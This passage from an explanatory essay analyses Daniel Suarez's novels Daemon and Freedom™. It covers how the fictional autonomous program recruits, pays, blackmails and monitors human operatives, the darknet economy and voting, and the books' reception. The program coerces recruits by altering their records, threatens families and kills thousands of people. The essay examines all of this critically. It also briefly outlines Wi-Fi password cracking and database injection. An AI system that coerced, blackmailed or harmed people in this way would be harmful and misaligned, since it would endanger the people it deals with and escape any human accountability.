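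The plotters would also profit from the destruction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the immune companies make up 20 percent of all companies' total value. If they took over all the business of the other 80 percent, they would be worth five times as much. If half of all business vanished, they would still be worth two and a half times as much. The plotters would lose money only if less than a fifth of all business survived. Sobol had persuaded companies to obey him by promising them market share, and the plotters apply the same reasoning to the whole world economy.

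The plotters' plan depends on people still needing to buy from the immune companies, but the darknet communities are learning to grow their own food and make their own tools. The Major realizes that this could make the plotters' investments worthless.

The Australian executive reacts differently to the same threat. He tells Sebeck that the Destroy function is like a grenade pin that "anyone can pull", and he takes this as a reason to give up his long supply chains and make parts to order on local machines. His business would then be simpler and have less to lose if someone used the function.

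## How does it recruit, pay and discipline people?

The Daemon needs people for physical work, such as fitting a car with steel brackets that a captured company has ordered. It finds many of them through Sobol's games and others by telephone. Its calls use interactive voice response, the technology behind automated phone lines, which plays a prompt and identifies which of a few expected answers the person gave. The Daemon can't negotiate or calm anyone's doubts this way, so it has to make an offer attractive enough, or a threat serious enough, that it needs only a yes or no.

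### Three recruits

Gragg has to prove the most. He sells stolen identities, and he has just let gangsters he cheated kill his partner in his place. According to *Book Report* (pheloniusfriar, 2022), a blogger's chapter-by-chapter account of the first novel, Gragg is in hiding when a Nazi officer in one of Sobol's games sets him a riddle. The answer is a set of map coordinates. He drives there and finds a wireless signal that lets him into a secret level of the game, but he has to break into a protected network to get any further.

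According to Palo Alto Networks' reviewer, Gragg makes the wireless router repeat the exchange in which devices prove they know the password, records it, and tries words from a list until one fits. He then breaks into a computer on the network, and from there into a web server, by sending it database commands in place of ordinary text. The reviewer says the tools are real and the attack could have worked in 2006. This makes the break-in a good test, since anyone who passes has already done the kind of work the Daemon recruits people to do.

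At the end, the voice questions Gragg under threat of death. He survives, and a recording of Sobol praises him until he weeps on his knees. An unimpressed pheloniusfriar reads this as Gragg finding the father he never had. The program hardly needs to threaten him after that. It offers him the power and approval he badly wants, and he becomes its most dangerous fighter.

The Daemon recruits Mosely while he is in a privately run maximum-security prison, where he has to sell magazines by phone to lonely housewives. One day its voice comes on the line and promises to take care of him in return for his services. The Daemon knows Mosely from his records and can change them. Within a day the prison system moves him twice, each time to lower security, and then releases him.

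When Mosely gets cold feet, the program warns him that it could easily put him back in prison, and TV Tropes gives the example of a new record as a child molester. He then goes where it sends him. Machines strap him down and drug him, and the program interrogates him inside a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. He would have died if he had failed. After he passes, he gets help finding his son, whom he hasn't seen since before he went to prison, and takes the boy away from drug dealers to an excellent boarding school. Mosely has reason to be grateful for the school, but the Daemon also knows where his son is.

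Anderson, the television reporter, loses her job in a merger. She doesn't listen the first time the voice calls to offer her work. It calls again and offers an exclusive story if she does what it tells her. An early task is to film Sebeck and his secret mistress from the building next door. Soon she is living in luxury on the Pacific island of Nauru and investigating international finance.

Anderson, the Daemon's own reporter, produces propaganda for it and also supplies one of the news reports its task loop depends on. Sobol has told Sebeck that, when Sebeck is close to death, he should say he accepts the Daemon. Sebeck says so in an interview with Anderson, and a forgotten server in China finds the phrase in the news and sets off the next event.

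TV Tropes describes the Daemon's usual offer as fame and fortune or a quick death, but Anderson ignores the first call and nothing happens to her. Her danger comes later, once she has helped to frame an innocent man and can't expose the Daemon without exposing herself.

Giguère describes the followers as disenfranchised people, victims of the free market's arbitrary ups and downs. This fits Anderson well but the other two rather badly, since one is a thief and the other a convicted killer. All three have little to lose by saying yes to the Daemon.

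### Games as a selection test

After Sobol's funeral, the Daemon emails the world in his name, saying he put a backdoor in the software that runs his games. To programmers, a backdoor is a hidden way into a system, so the announcement sounds like a security warning. Ross works out that the backdoor is an actual door inside the game, and that the Daemon recruits people through it.

Kevin Carson's review on P2P Foundation says that scripts behind this door select players for skill and certain personality traits. A game records what people do when they are stuck or could gain by betraying a friend, while a job interviewer relies largely on what applicants say about themselves. Most players don't suspect that anyone will use the record to hire them.

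Testing this way also takes very little work, because the Daemon doesn't have to read job applications. If a million people play and the game sets three hidden tests in a row, each of which one player in twenty passes, 125 people are left.

Palo Alto Networks' reviewer thinks good players of online games have skills that outsiders overlook. They learn to organize large groups around the world, work as a team, judge both sides' strengths and weaknesses, and plan operations around them. His example is a January 2014 battle in *Eve Online*, a game of space trade and war in which large fleets take years to build. According to the press report he cites, more than 5,000 players took part and lost ships worth more than $200,000 in real money.

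This is a good argument for recruiting the person who led one of those fleets. It is less relevant to Gragg, who mostly works alone and whose test is about breaking into computers. It also gives little evidence about whether a good planner would commit murder. Killing a game character does no lasting harm, and many people who enjoy it would call the police if a game asked them to hurt a real person.

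The Daemon has to rely on interrogations, and TV Tropes says that nobody can deceive it because its sensors show what people are thinking. Real brain scanners are far less capable. Researchers can find differences between lies and truthful answers in cooperative volunteers, but they haven't shown that a scan can reliably catch a determined liar.

Killing candidates who fail keeps them from talking, but the deaths could draw police attention. If the Daemon interrogates 1,000 people and rejects one in five, it kills 200 people. Many of them would have had the same game on their computers, and a detective could notice that.

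The selection also shapes the Daemon's following. Carson says the thousands of early recruits are disproportionately misfits and sociopaths. They are useful for fighting the police, but later the darknet mostly needs farmers and machinists, and it has to deal with Loki, an early recruit who is bored and heavily armed.

### Dividing the work

The first murder in the story depends on a maintenance contractor who thinks he is doing an ordinary job. A computer sends him a work order, so he raises a cable across a path, and Pavlos dies when his motorcycle hits it.

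Late in *Daemon*, Suarez shows the same method on a larger scale. A voice on a GPS phone tells people where to go in a city and what to say. One person hands over a part, another joins it to a second part and passes it on, and each person knows only one step. The instructions arrive only as people need them, so there isn't a complete plan for anyone to find.

Suppose a weapon takes forty such steps, and an undercover police officer gets one of the jobs. She learns what one part looks like, who gave it to her and who took it. Even if the police arrest those two people, they won't learn what the other parts are for, and the Daemon can replace both workers by evening. But if she hides a tracking device in the part before passing it on, the police can follow it along the rest of the chain to the finished weapon. Keeping the workers ignorant doesn't prevent this, because the parts still have to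 end up in the same place.

The machine shops divide the work much less. Carson describes a shop with a computer-controlled mill, which cuts metal to a digital design. The shop turns cars and motorcycles into automated combat vehicles to the Daemon's specifications. In pheloniusfriar's account, a group of men build a driverless car and release it into the desert. They must know that the car drives itself, but they may not know what it will do.

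The Daemon next has them build a machine whose only purpose is to kill people efficiently, and it no longer hides that purpose from them. It got them used to the work by starting with a car and making each job only a little worse than the last.

Mosely, who ranks much higher, can see still more. His glasses guide him through killing a group of spammers, one of many attacks in which the Daemon's operatives kill more than 6,000 spammers in 83 countries. The operatives at the scene know they are killing people. So people learn more about the Daemon's work as they prove reliable, or as they become too deeply involved to leave.

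### Who is responsible for the killings?

The contractor who raised the cable that killed Pavlos is an innocent agent under common law, so the blame falls on Sobol, who used him. Sobol can't be tried because he is dead.

The men in the machine shop can't claim they didn't know the purpose of a machine built only for killing. Mosely could say the Daemon forced him, but English law and many American states don't accept duress as a defense to murder.

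The people in the middle are harder to judge. Suppose a voice on the phone pays a woman $100 to collect a long steel blade from one stranger and give it to another. She doesn't know that it will go on a robot motorcycle, but she might well wonder what it's for. If she suspects a crime and deliberately avoids finding out, many courts would treat her much as if she had known. If she suspects nothing, she is as innocent as the contractor.

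If forty people each carry out part of a murder, each could be guilty of the whole crime if all of them knew the purpose, and none would be if none of them knew. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning blame in such cases the problem of many hands. The Daemon makes it worse than usual, because in most organizations at least one living manager saw how the pieces fitted together.

In *Freedom™*, Sebeck gives a bleaker explanation of why people obey the Daemon. In a passage on charlesreid1, he says that people "will do whatever a computer screen tells them", and that somebody could run the next Holocaust from a fast-food register. The men in the machine shop are evidence for his view, because they know what they are making and carry on. Dividing the work keeps the plan secret, but people sometimes obey the Daemon even without that secrecy.

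### Keeping people loyal

Anyone who hires someone faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The principal, who wants the work done, can't watch the agent all the time, and the agent may gain by cheating. The problem is severe for the Daemon because it can't meet its operatives to judge their honesty, and its enemies have plenty of money to bribe them.

Suppose the Daemon pays an operative $500 for a job, and the government offers him $5,000 to betray it. He can't collect both, so he would gain $4,500 by switching sides. If the Daemon finds out, he loses $100,000. On average he does better by staying loyal if

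chance of detection × $100,000 > $5,000 − $500,

which means that the chance of detection must be more than 4.5 percent. The Daemon could miss nineteen traitors out of twenty and still make betrayal a bad bet. The required chance changes a good deal with the numbers:

| Situation | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| Pay $500, bribe $5,000, loss $100,000 | 4.5% |
| Pay rises to $2,500 | 2.5% |
| Bribe rises to $50,000 | 49.5% |
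| Loss rises to $1 million | 0.45% |

Higher pay helps keep operatives loyal, but the Daemon has to pay it to every loyal operative for every job. Threatening a harsher punishment costs the Daemon no money until someone tests the threat.

Even without violence, an operative who earns $500 a week and expects to keep earning it for four years would lose about $104,000 if the Daemon dropped him. In *Freedom™* he would also lose medical care, a pension and help with his debts. According to TV Tropes, completing tasks earns operatives credits and levels, which unlock better weapons and devices. These rewards give operatives an especially strong reason to stay, because a high level is worthless outside the network.

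The Daemon can detect betrayal because operatives are so easy to see. Their phones and glasses show where they are, and their rank and rating float above their heads for other operatives to read. Suppose an operative works near ten others, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of noticing that he has changed sides. The chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096,

or about 9.6 percent, more than twice what the Daemon needs in the first example. None of the ten has to be a good spy.

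Members of the darknet also undergo random brain scans. A remote operator conducts them double-blind, so neither side knows who the other is. Many members resent the scans as an invasion of privacy, and one darknet poster responds by asking whether citizens of a democracy have a right to lie about important matters. Suarez told Frank Rieger that the reputation system richly rewards improvements and "will kill you if you try to wreck the system".

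But monitoring that punishes innocent people weakens the reason to be loyal. If the Daemon wrongly accuses 2 percent of its loyal operatives, loyal operatives lose an average of $2,000 each. The chance of catching a real traitor then has to exceed 6.5 percent, instead of 4.5, to deter betrayal. If loyal people were as likely to be punished as traitors, the threat would not deter betrayal, however severe the punishment.

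The monitoring can also be fooled, because it tracks accounts more easily than the people using them. The government's task force gets hold of an operative's eyeball and uses it to switch on a pair of the Daemon's glasses. Anyone who steals an identity this way also gets its good reputation.

Money alone can't explain why so few operatives betray the Daemon. The Major flies $1.8 billion in cash into the Midwest for his campaign, which would be $180,000 each if shared among 10,000 operatives. In the first example, a bribe that size would make betrayal profitable even if the Daemon caught every traitor. To survive an enemy with that much money, the Daemon must have followers who either fear something much worse than losing $100,000 or want the Daemon to win.

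### Employees, believers or captives?

Loki tells an NSA agent that the Daemon's followers don't obey "like automatons". This is true of Loki, who enjoys the work, sets many of his own goals and would probably do some of it for nothing. But the people who carry parts across a city on instructions from a voice on the phone do obey almost like automatons.

Giguère asks what it means to say the Daemon motivates people. It might guide them, seduce them into giving up their own judgment, or have a plan so reasonable that they follow it naturally. No single answer fits all three recruits.

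One way to tell an offer from a threat is that refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than he would otherwise have been, while refusing an offer does not. When the voice first calls Mosely, it makes him an offer, although a hard one to turn down, because refusing would only mean staying in prison. After his release, he is a captive of the same voice, because refusing would mean going back, possibly with a more shameful crime on his record.

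Anderson is closer to an employee, at least at first. She turned down the job once without suffering for it, and later takes it for the money and fame. Gragg is a believer by the time he gets off his knees, but he could leave only until the questioning began.

The Daemon also makes promises that work as threats. When Sebeck wakes after his supposed execution, Sobol tells him in a recording that he must keep doing as he is told and that his family will be very well taken care of. Sebeck understands this as a threat to them if he stops.

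By the second novel, most followers are a different kind of person. Carson says millions of ordinary people join, attracted by an idealistic vision of a better life. The farmer in Iowa who stops planting corn is no more a captive than someone joining a cooperative, and Loki's claim is much more convincing for people like him. But these volunteers still join a network that was built through coercion and kills people who try to wreck it.

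### Real software that manages workers

Fourmilab's review describes the Daemon as a role-playing game engine connected to the real world, which rewards people with real money, power and prestige. Ordinary companies also use software to hand out work and judge how well people do it. A ride-hailing app selects which driver to offer a trip to, gives him directions and collects the passenger's rating of him. Delivery apps do much the same with couriers. A worker whose ratings fall too low may lose his account without ever meeting a manager.

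The loyalty calculation also applies with much smaller penalties. Suppose a passenger offers a driver an extra $50 to cancel the trip in the app and take cash. If the driver's account is worth $10,000 in future income, and the company catches one such driver in a hundred, cheating costs him an average of $100 in lost income. He should refuse even though he would almost certainly get away with it.

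Online piecework, which pays people tiny amounts for small tasks such as labeling pictures, is closer to Sobol's games. The New Republic, reviewing the game designer Adrian Hon's book *You've Been Played*, criticizes companies for presenting this work as an innocent game whose "players" are free to "choose" their tasks. The reviewer tried it and earned fewer than 20 coins. Hon calls the use of points, levels and streaks outside games "the twenty-first century's most advanced form of behavioral control". He knows how well they can work because he made *Zombies, Run!*, a popular app that gets people to exercise.

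That seems too strong for most apps, since a badge is easy to ignore. It is more convincing for apps that use a score to decide who gets the next job. Gragg cares about his levels because they give him weapons, and a driver cares about his rating because he needs the work to pay his rent.

The article *Gamification* distinguishes between games that managers impose to get more work out of people and games that workers invent to resist control. For example, drivers might make a game of beating the app by all logging off until fares go up. They have to know one another to do this. The Daemon's parts carriers meet only the people immediately before and after them, so they would find it very hard to organize a strike.

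Drivers also have ways to object that the Daemon's operatives lack. A driver who loses his account unfairly can complain to the company and, in many places, sue it. Mosely can't sue the Daemon, and if he tried to explain himself over the phone, it would recognize only the few answers Sobol had thought of.

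## What economy do its followers build, and whom does it serve?

People who join the darknet in *Freedom™* have a say in how it works, while Mosely can't reason with the voice on his phone. The network that guided him to the spammers now also helps farmers order machine parts.

### Greeley and the Fossen farm

The best example is Greeley, Iowa, and the farms around it. Hank Fossen, whose family has farmed there for three generations, is fighting a lawsuit from the seed company Halperin Organix, which plants its patented crops on his land and then accuses him of stealing them. His daughter Jenna, who joins the darknet before he does, tells him that the family has earned its legal protection and that the lawsuit will go away.

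Fossen has already concluded that industrial farming makes no sense. The review *Daemon & Freedom™*, on the website Shorthand Social, quotes him explaining that farmers used oil and groundwater to get more from the land than it could sustain. Taxpayers covered the costs through crop subsidies and military spending to secure the oil. According to TV Tropes, the company's corn can't feed anyone until a factory has processed it.

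Carson's review on P2P Foundation quotes a farmer near Greeley on what replaces this. His cattle graze on native prairie grasses instead of eating corn. Chickens follow them across the fields, eating insects from the manure, and the chickens' droppings fertilize the soil for crops. Two ten-kilowatt wind turbines supply electricity, and flywheel batteries store it in the motion of a spinning wheel. If the turbines average a quarter of their full output, in a year they produce

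2 × 10 kW × 0.25 × 8,760 hours = 43,800 kilowatt-hours,

or about as much as four American homes use. That sounds reasonable for a small farm, although flywheels gradually lose their energy, so a windless week would be a problem.

The farm trades food and raw materials to Greeley for printed electronics, precision parts, tools and software. If a water pump breaks, the farmer puts on his glasses and finds a design for the broken part in D-Space, which uses GPS coordinates to tie virtual objects to places and small radio chips to tie them to physical things (Carson 2016, *The Desktop Regulatory State*). He negotiates a price with a machinist on Main Street, who loads the design into a computer-controlled mill and cuts the part that afternoon.

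Carson quotes a rule for this kind of economy from John Robb, a writer on security and resilient communities: "Localize production, virtualize everything else." Two holons a thousand miles apart can share a pump design without shipping a pump, so both can still fix their pumps if a drought or a war cuts the roads between them.

But the virtual half of the economy needs hardware that no holon could make. The United States military runs the GPS satellites, and the most advanced computer chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars. Greeley could manage for years without new chips, but its glasses and milling machines would eventually wear out.

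The farmer pays in darknet credits, which members earn by completing tasks such as building tools or training newcomers. The machinist accepts the credits because he can spend them on the farmer's beef. The levy on captured companies also pays for members' medical care, retirement and debt relief. Suppose these benefits cost $5,000 a year for each of 5 million members, or $25 billion. At 0.6 percent of revenue, the levy would raise that amount from about 4,200 companies with revenue of $1 billion each, which fits the thousands of companies the Daemon controls.

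With 50 million members, the bill would be ten times as high. Every machinist who leaves a captured company to open a shop in Greeley also makes that company a little poorer. If the darknet keeps growing, the holons will eventually have to pay for their own doctors.

### Levels, scores and votes

Levels go up to 200, and a high level doesn't require a good reputation score. A new machinist might have a low level and excellent ratings. Loki's ratings are terrible because he is rude and spiteful, but he has one of the highest levels on the darknet and commands an army of robot motorcycles.

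In *Book review*, Matt Cutts, who worked on search at Google, describes the reputation system as a bit of a cross between Whuffie and PageRank. Whuffie is the currency in Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, where people become rich by earning others' respect. PageRank is Google's method of ranking web pages by the links they receive, with links from important pages counting for more.

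If darknet scores work like PageRank, praise from one respected machinist could outweigh praise from ten newcomers. This would make it harder to cheat with fake accounts. It would also help respected people keep their high scores, since their friends' scores rise with their own.

Members rate each other and also vote. In a passage on Goodreads' *Freedom™ Quotes*, a character says the darknet "hard-codes democracy into the DNA of civilization", meaning that democracy is written into the program itself, where ordinary users can't change it. The character complains that ordinary voters choose only once every few years, on things they have no chance of affecting. Darknet members vote many times a day on things that directly affect them and their neighbors.

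A member who votes twenty times a day and thinks for two minutes before each vote spends about 243 hours a year voting, or six full working weeks. A farmer at harvest time would probably vote without thinking or skip it, so people with free time would have more influence. It helps that many votes concern things the farmer already knows about, such as whether the new pump part fits.

### How the members stop Loki

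Loki's attack on Sky Ranch is the hardest test of the system. He keeps his weapons despite the members' bad ratings. Only the virtual figure of Merritt can take them away, by cutting his level from 60 to 10.

According to TV Tropes, the figure must give up one of its own levels for each one it takes, so it loses fifty by demoting Loki. Members restore its power almost at once by donating their own levels. Because members can combine their levels against any one person, nobody can become too powerful to stop. Unlike an angry vote, the process also requires members to give up something they value.

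TV Tropes takes Loki's demotion as proof that the new society is better than the old one, which kept giving the Major power no matter what he did. The comparison is fair, but Loki loses his level only after he has killed many people. Earlier in the book, he ruins a stranger's credit rating for cutting in line and isn't demoted for it. The stranger isn't a member, so he can't give Loki a bad rating.

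Loki is also an easy case, since he is guilty and thousands of people can see what he is doing. An innocent member whom everyone hates would be in much more danger. If each donor gives one level, fifty people are enough for a demotion like Loki's, and on a network of millions, almost any well-known member has fifty enemies.

Reputation scores can go wrong in the same way. Suppose fifty customers have given a machinist an average of 4.5 out of 5. She then opposes a popular plan to dam the river, and 500 angry people give her a 1. Her average falls to

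(50 × 4.5 + 500 × 1) / 550 ≈ 1.3,

even though her work is as good as ever. If the system counted only people who had done business with her, and twenty of the 500 had, her score would still be 3.5. A rule like this would protect her from strangers, but probably not from neighbors who believed a false story about her.

Courts try to protect unpopular people by making the accuser prove the charge and letting the accused answer it, and most allow an appeal. The simulated figure of Merritt, who is dead, gives Loki a warning and a chance to stop, which wouldn't help someone who had done nothing. The members made the figure as much like Merritt as they could, and everyone agrees he was honorable, so it might well refuse to punish an innocent person, though that is a lot to expect of a simulation.

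Suarez's first book gives a strong reason not to trust a crowd to decide who is guilty. Nearly everyone in it believes that Sebeck invented the Daemon, because the Daemon has planted the evidence, and a vote would have condemned him even faster than the court did. The darknet's public records make lying harder, but the Major shows that a thief can act under another member's name, and the victim could get the bad ratings.

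### Who can change the rules?

In the first book, the Daemon sets the tasks and uses people to carry out its plan. In the second, members set many of the tasks and vote on the results, so the program is largely carrying out the members' plan.

Members don't have equal control over the program, though. Those with the highest levels do the most to reshape it, and Suarez called them the Daemon's "priestly caste" in his interview with Frank Rieger. He compared the Daemon with credit-scoring software and described the experts who maintain that software in similar terms, saying they "alone know their dark mysteries". A farmer can vote against a result he dislikes, but he may not know which rule produced it.

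This Week at the Library (2019) noticed the same tension. It saw the Daemon becoming a "distributive economy and democracy", but thought Sobol's imprint was still very strong because the network sorts people into classes and levels, as his games did. Members can adapt this system, but they still work within it. TV Tropes says Sobol got the idea for the whole project from the stable economies that players created in those games.

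It is also unclear how far a reformer could go, since the system kills people who try to wreck it. Suppose a member campaigns to abolish levels and let everyone issue tasks. Her campaign would count as an improvement to the darknet if most people liked the idea, but if they hated it, somebody could call her a wrecker, and she could be killed.

The members don't get to vote on whether the Daemon should continue to exist. Sobol leaves that decision to Sebeck alone, though everyone on the darknet can follow his journey. If Sebeck had chosen to destroy the Daemon, the members would all have lost their money, medical care and defenses.

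### Who gains, and who pays?

The darknet does return economic power to the people inside it. Fossen used to depend on a seed company, a corn processor and a government subsidy, and now he can sell food to people he knows. The machinist owns her tools or shares them with neighbors. This economy needs more people as it grows, unlike the economies in some stories about machines, because local workshops employ more people than one enormous factory making the same things.

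Outsiders do much worse. Members call them NPCs, short for non-player characters, the scripted background figures in a game. Sebeck calls the term obnoxious. Laney Price replies that the public only chooses from the options it is given and so has little real power to decide. Even if Price is right, the name makes it easier to ignore what outsiders want. Loki treats them as game pieces and kills them eagerly when he can.

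The new economy also harms many outsiders who never agreed to it. When the Daemon erases the records of a company that refuses to pay, the company's employees may lose their jobs even though they had no say in the decision. The killing is much more extensive than some readers remember. TV Tropes says the Daemon murdered fewer than a dozen people at the start and went on to improve billions of lives. Carson's review counts dozens of law enforcement officers among the dead at Sobol's house alone. More than 6,000 spammers and dozens of financiers are later killed without trial.

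Sobol argues that doing nothing would have been worse. He says that Mayan leaders used up their resources and then tried to be "the last ones to starve to death", and that the people behind the global economy will do the same. His image claims that billions would die in the collapse. If a collapse would kill 2 billion people, and the Daemon made it only one percentage point less likely, it would save an average of 20 million lives, so by this reasoning the deaths of 6,000 spammers hardly matter.

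That is why the argument is dangerous. It would still justify the Daemon if the Daemon had killed a million people, and it depends entirely on Sobol's forecast, which nobody could check before he acted. The Major uses much the same argument to defend torture, saying that civilization needs people willing to do "whatever is necessary". The reviewer on Shorthand Social points out that the disaster Sobol predicted hasn't happened yet in the real world.

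Sobol has a better answer on consent, because the old rulers didn't ask for much of it either. A 2010 review on the blog Automatic Ballpoint picks out a scene in which somebody tells a man that he is walking on a privately owned Main Street, with "permission to trespass revocable at will". He had probably thought he was on a public road. But this doesn't mean Sobol had consent himself. Fossen can consent to joining the darknet, but not on behalf of the people it killed before he arrived.

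### A plan for real communities?

Carson is much more enthusiastic. He thinks the Daemon was only a "midwife", whose violence helped create a society that no longer depends on it. In his 2016 book, he says D-Space strengthens towns by giving neighbors information about the place they share, instead of drawing them into a separate online world. On this reading, the glasses help the farmer and the machinist find each other and build something of their own.

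Robb, whose praise appears on the jacket of *Freedom™*, called the book a fictional account of "the next American revolution". He was to some extent praising his own ideas, since Suarez thanked him as an adviser on *Daemon* and recommended his *Brave New War* at the end of *Freedom™*.

Robb also took the word "darknet" from the novels, crediting Suarez in blog posts from late 2009 and early 2010 that Carson's book reproduces. He proposed that communities write their economic rules into software and change them "by popular consent". If a community became unfair, its members should leave and start another. In an interview on P2P Foundation, he said he meant these economies to connect resilient communities that might otherwise be isolated. He feared that small communities on their own would get poorer or fall prey to somebody stronger.

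The right to leave is the biggest difference between Robb's plan and Suarez's story. If several darknets competed for members, the machinist with the ruined score could move to one with fairer ratings. In *Freedom™* there is only one darknet, and her level and credits would be worth nothing outside it.

A real network called Las Indias is closer to Robb's version. Its members started a cooperative in 2002 with about 3,000 euros, before either novel came out. By 2012 they were based mainly in Madrid and Montevideo and had four cooperatives, which shared part of their surplus. David de Ugarte, one of the founders, told an interviewer that people who leave take what they contributed with them. He has also called Suarez's darknet a kindred idea and recommended Freenet, an existing anonymous network, as a primitive version of it.

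Las Indias shows that people can build something like a holon without blackmailing anyone, but only slowly. De Ugarte slept in the office at first because the business couldn't pay him. Ten years later there were four small cooperatives. The Daemon uses stolen money and robot motorcycles to recruit millions of people in much less time.

### A guide or a dictator?

Christian Giguère is more interested in what the Daemon does to people's minds than in whether the holons would work. He compares it to the Stoics' *hegemonikon*, or "directing principle", the part of a person that guides thought and action. He also mentions the Roman writer Apuleius, who saw a daemon as an intimate counselor that accompanied people as they reflected. In Giguère's reading, the Daemon forces people to ask what their lives are for. It breaks up an order that had confined their creative powers, and what they do next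 comes from their own curiosity.

The idea of the Daemon as a counselor fits Fossen very well. He had known for years that his farm made no sense, and the darknet gave him a chance to act on that. The idea is harder to apply to Mosely, because the Daemon can send him back to prison for ignoring its advice. Giguère acknowledges the violence and compares Sobol's method to an olive press that purifies by crushing. But a guide that uses violence against people who take another path is hard to tell apart from a dictator.

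The reviewer on Shorthand Social calls the Daemon near-perfect "as an employer, or a dictator". It tells people what it wants, rewards success, punishes failure and gives everyone a clear way to get ahead. He describes the first book as a "guilty flirtation with Singapore style fascism" disguised as a warning, and thinks Suarez supports the Daemon wholeheartedly in the second. Still, he rereads both novels regularly, and afterwards he wishes he had an allotment or a business with a 3D printer.

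The A.V. Club's *Daniel Suarez* calls *Freedom™* the greatest "liberal utopian fantasy featuring autonomous killer motorcycles" and finds it highly problematic. The reviewer thinks Suarez tries to do too much and has his characters lecture each other about farming and direct democracy. But the reviewer credits him with showing that people with too much power can appear anywhere and hurt anyone. Loki, who belongs to the side Suarez likes, is the obvious example.

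The villains are the best evidence for the charge of wish fulfillment. The Major's orders to massacre the darknet communities make the Daemon look good by comparison, so Suarez never has to show why Greeley is better than an ordinary town with a decent mayor, a farm cooperative and a working court.

In Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011), John Walker leaves the question open and considers the ambiguity part of the novel's genius. He can imagine the darknet freeing people from a system that crushes them, but also a dark age in which humans become "peripherals in a vast computing grid", like printers attached to a computer. He expects most readers to finish the book undecided.

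### What Suarez wanted

Suarez told Time that he shared the novels' criticism of corporate culture, but that he wasn't against corporations and had one himself. He said he opposed "unanswerable concentrations of power", whether held by governments, private companies or religious figures. By that standard he should also oppose the Daemon, at least in the first book, where nobody can hold it accountable.

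Suarez also thought efficiency could weaken democracy, because an efficient system needs fewer people to run it. He wanted "a little bit of inefficiency", with regions solving problems in different ways so that one failure wouldn't bring all of them down. He complained that even our trash cans come from 8,000 miles away. He wanted people to live in regions that could look after themselves and make their own decisions, but he didn't want everyone to become a farmer or a survivalist.

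In his 2015 interview with Kuhr, Suarez said the world couldn't feed its more than 7 billion people if it gave up technology. He was more worried about social media companies, which can cut people off or sell their data without asking them. He wanted checks and balances on these networks and urged people to build their own local networks that would be hard to spy on.

When Time's interviewer said the darknet reminded him of the utopian socialist experiments of the 19th century, Suarez replied, "Yeah, isn't that scary?" He had taken a class on utopias and dystopias and knew how quickly one could become the other. Some readers had asked him whether he wanted them to build the world in the books. He told them to slow down, saying "this is not a how-to manual" and that he only wanted people to think about it.

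## What did security professionals and other readers make of the books?

Suarez had to tell some readers to slow down, partly because *Daemon* first reached people who could imagine building parts of it. Bloggers, programmers and Google employees passed the self-published edition around for more than a year before a large publisher bought the book. The security professionals who reviewed it liked it for much the same reason as these early readers, which was that Suarez plainly knew how corporate computers work.

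### How the book got around

J. Steven York (2009), a novelist who distrusts self-publishing, went through the press coverage to find out how successful *Daemon* had really been. Suarez had approached dozens of literary agents, and only three read the book. York found 233 listings for agents who handled general fiction. He also wrote that Suarez had apparently never sent the manuscript directly to a publisher, so he wasn't convinced that Suarez had needed to self-publish.

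Suarez started promoting *Daemon* before it went on sale. In October 2006, using the name Leinad Zeraus, he wrote to Wes Peters, a reviewer for *Dæmon News*. Its readers used the BSD operating systems and already knew what a daemon was. Peters published *Book review: Daemon* (2006) on 2 November. Suarez later told Publishers Weekly that he and his wife had designed a "viral campaign" aimed at influential bloggers and technical experts.

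The most important reader Suarez and his wife won over was Rick Klau, who worked at FeedBurner, a blog service that Google later bought. Early in 2007, a marketing person at Verdugo Press, which was really just the couple, offered him a copy. Klau had never heard of the author or the press and expected the book to be mediocre at best. In his review, *Daemon* (2007), he compared reading it to seeing *The Matrix* on opening day.

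In *Daemon is about to be a bestseller*, Klau (2009) says he then introduced Suarez to people he thought would like the book, and they told others. Matt Cutts recommended it to his own readers, and Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, supplied a blurb. The consultant Jim McGee (2007) reviewed it that September on Klau's recommendation. Several dozen of Klau's colleagues at Google read it, and one of them bought a copy for everybody in her department.

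A copy eventually reached Stewart Brand, cofounder of the Long Now Foundation. Brand emailed the Internet investor Joichi Ito to ask if he had read it. Ito called the book "extremely believable and realistic" in his post *DAEMON* (February 2008). Brand also introduced Suarez to Peter Schwartz, a futurist who knew people at Dutton.

Wired then published an article by Josh McHugh, which Rick Howard's source list dates to 21 April 2008. McHugh had needed the novel immediately, and no bookshop in the San Francisco area stocked it, so Suarez sent a courier to Klau's house to borrow his copy.

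According to York, *Daemon* had sold 1,200 copies by that March. He thought this was excellent for a self-published book but tiny by any other standard, and guessed that Suarez had made about $12,000. Dutton's two-book offer fell into a trade newsletter's top category, which starts at $500,000. York suspected that the Wired article did the most to bring about the deal, while Klau credits Schwartz. Both could easily be right, since an introduction gets a manuscript read and a magazine feature helps an editor argue for buying it.

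The talk at the Long Now Foundation came after the deal, so it can't have won the contract, but it did help build interest ahead of the Dutton edition. *What a Bunch of Bots Might Do* (2009) is by an audience member who had already read the book on Schwartz's recommendation. Readers recruited by Suarez's wife also helped build interest. In the comments on *Prepare for the Daemon* (Engestrom, 2009), a Swedish reader named Henrik Ahlen says he praised the book online and she then made him an "ambassador" for it. He passed a copy to another commenter, who also called himself an ambassador.

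Dutton published Daemon in hardback on 8 January 2009. Within three weeks, JR Peck had given it ten out of ten on Slashdot, a news site for programmers. By 1 February, when Suarez read from it in San Francisco, it had earned close to $1 million in foreign rights, according to the Long Now Foundation (2009).

York thought few writers could repeat this. A novel about the Internet is unusually easy to promote on the Internet, and Suarez had used some of the same bloggers for his research, so they were likely to enjoy the book. That is a good reason to discount some of the early praise, but it applies less to the praise from Klau, who started the book with low expectations and without knowing who had written it.

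### The security reviewers

Paul Asadoorian, who founded the podcast *Security Weekly* in 2005, reviewed *Daemon* for the trade site SC World. *Book Review: "Daemon"* calls the novel the best techno-thriller anyone will ever read, and Asadoorian says it changed how he sees the world. The last book to grip him as much was Clifford Stoll's *The Cuckoo's Egg*, a true story about catching a hacker, which he had read ten years earlier.

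Asadoorian usually laughed at hacking in films, but in *Daemon* he recognized attacks on wireless networks and web databases, and programs that hide deep inside an operating system. He was more interested in what the book might do for people outside his profession, who assume that computer crime happens to somebody else. He thought Suarez shared his podcast's aim of making people aware of the risks, and he expected readers to feel uneasy the next time they got an automated call from an airline about a delay. He felt uneasy himself when his Kindle, which could download software without his permission, began to show new pictures while he was reading. He was about to have Suarez on his show, so he had a small interest in the book's success.

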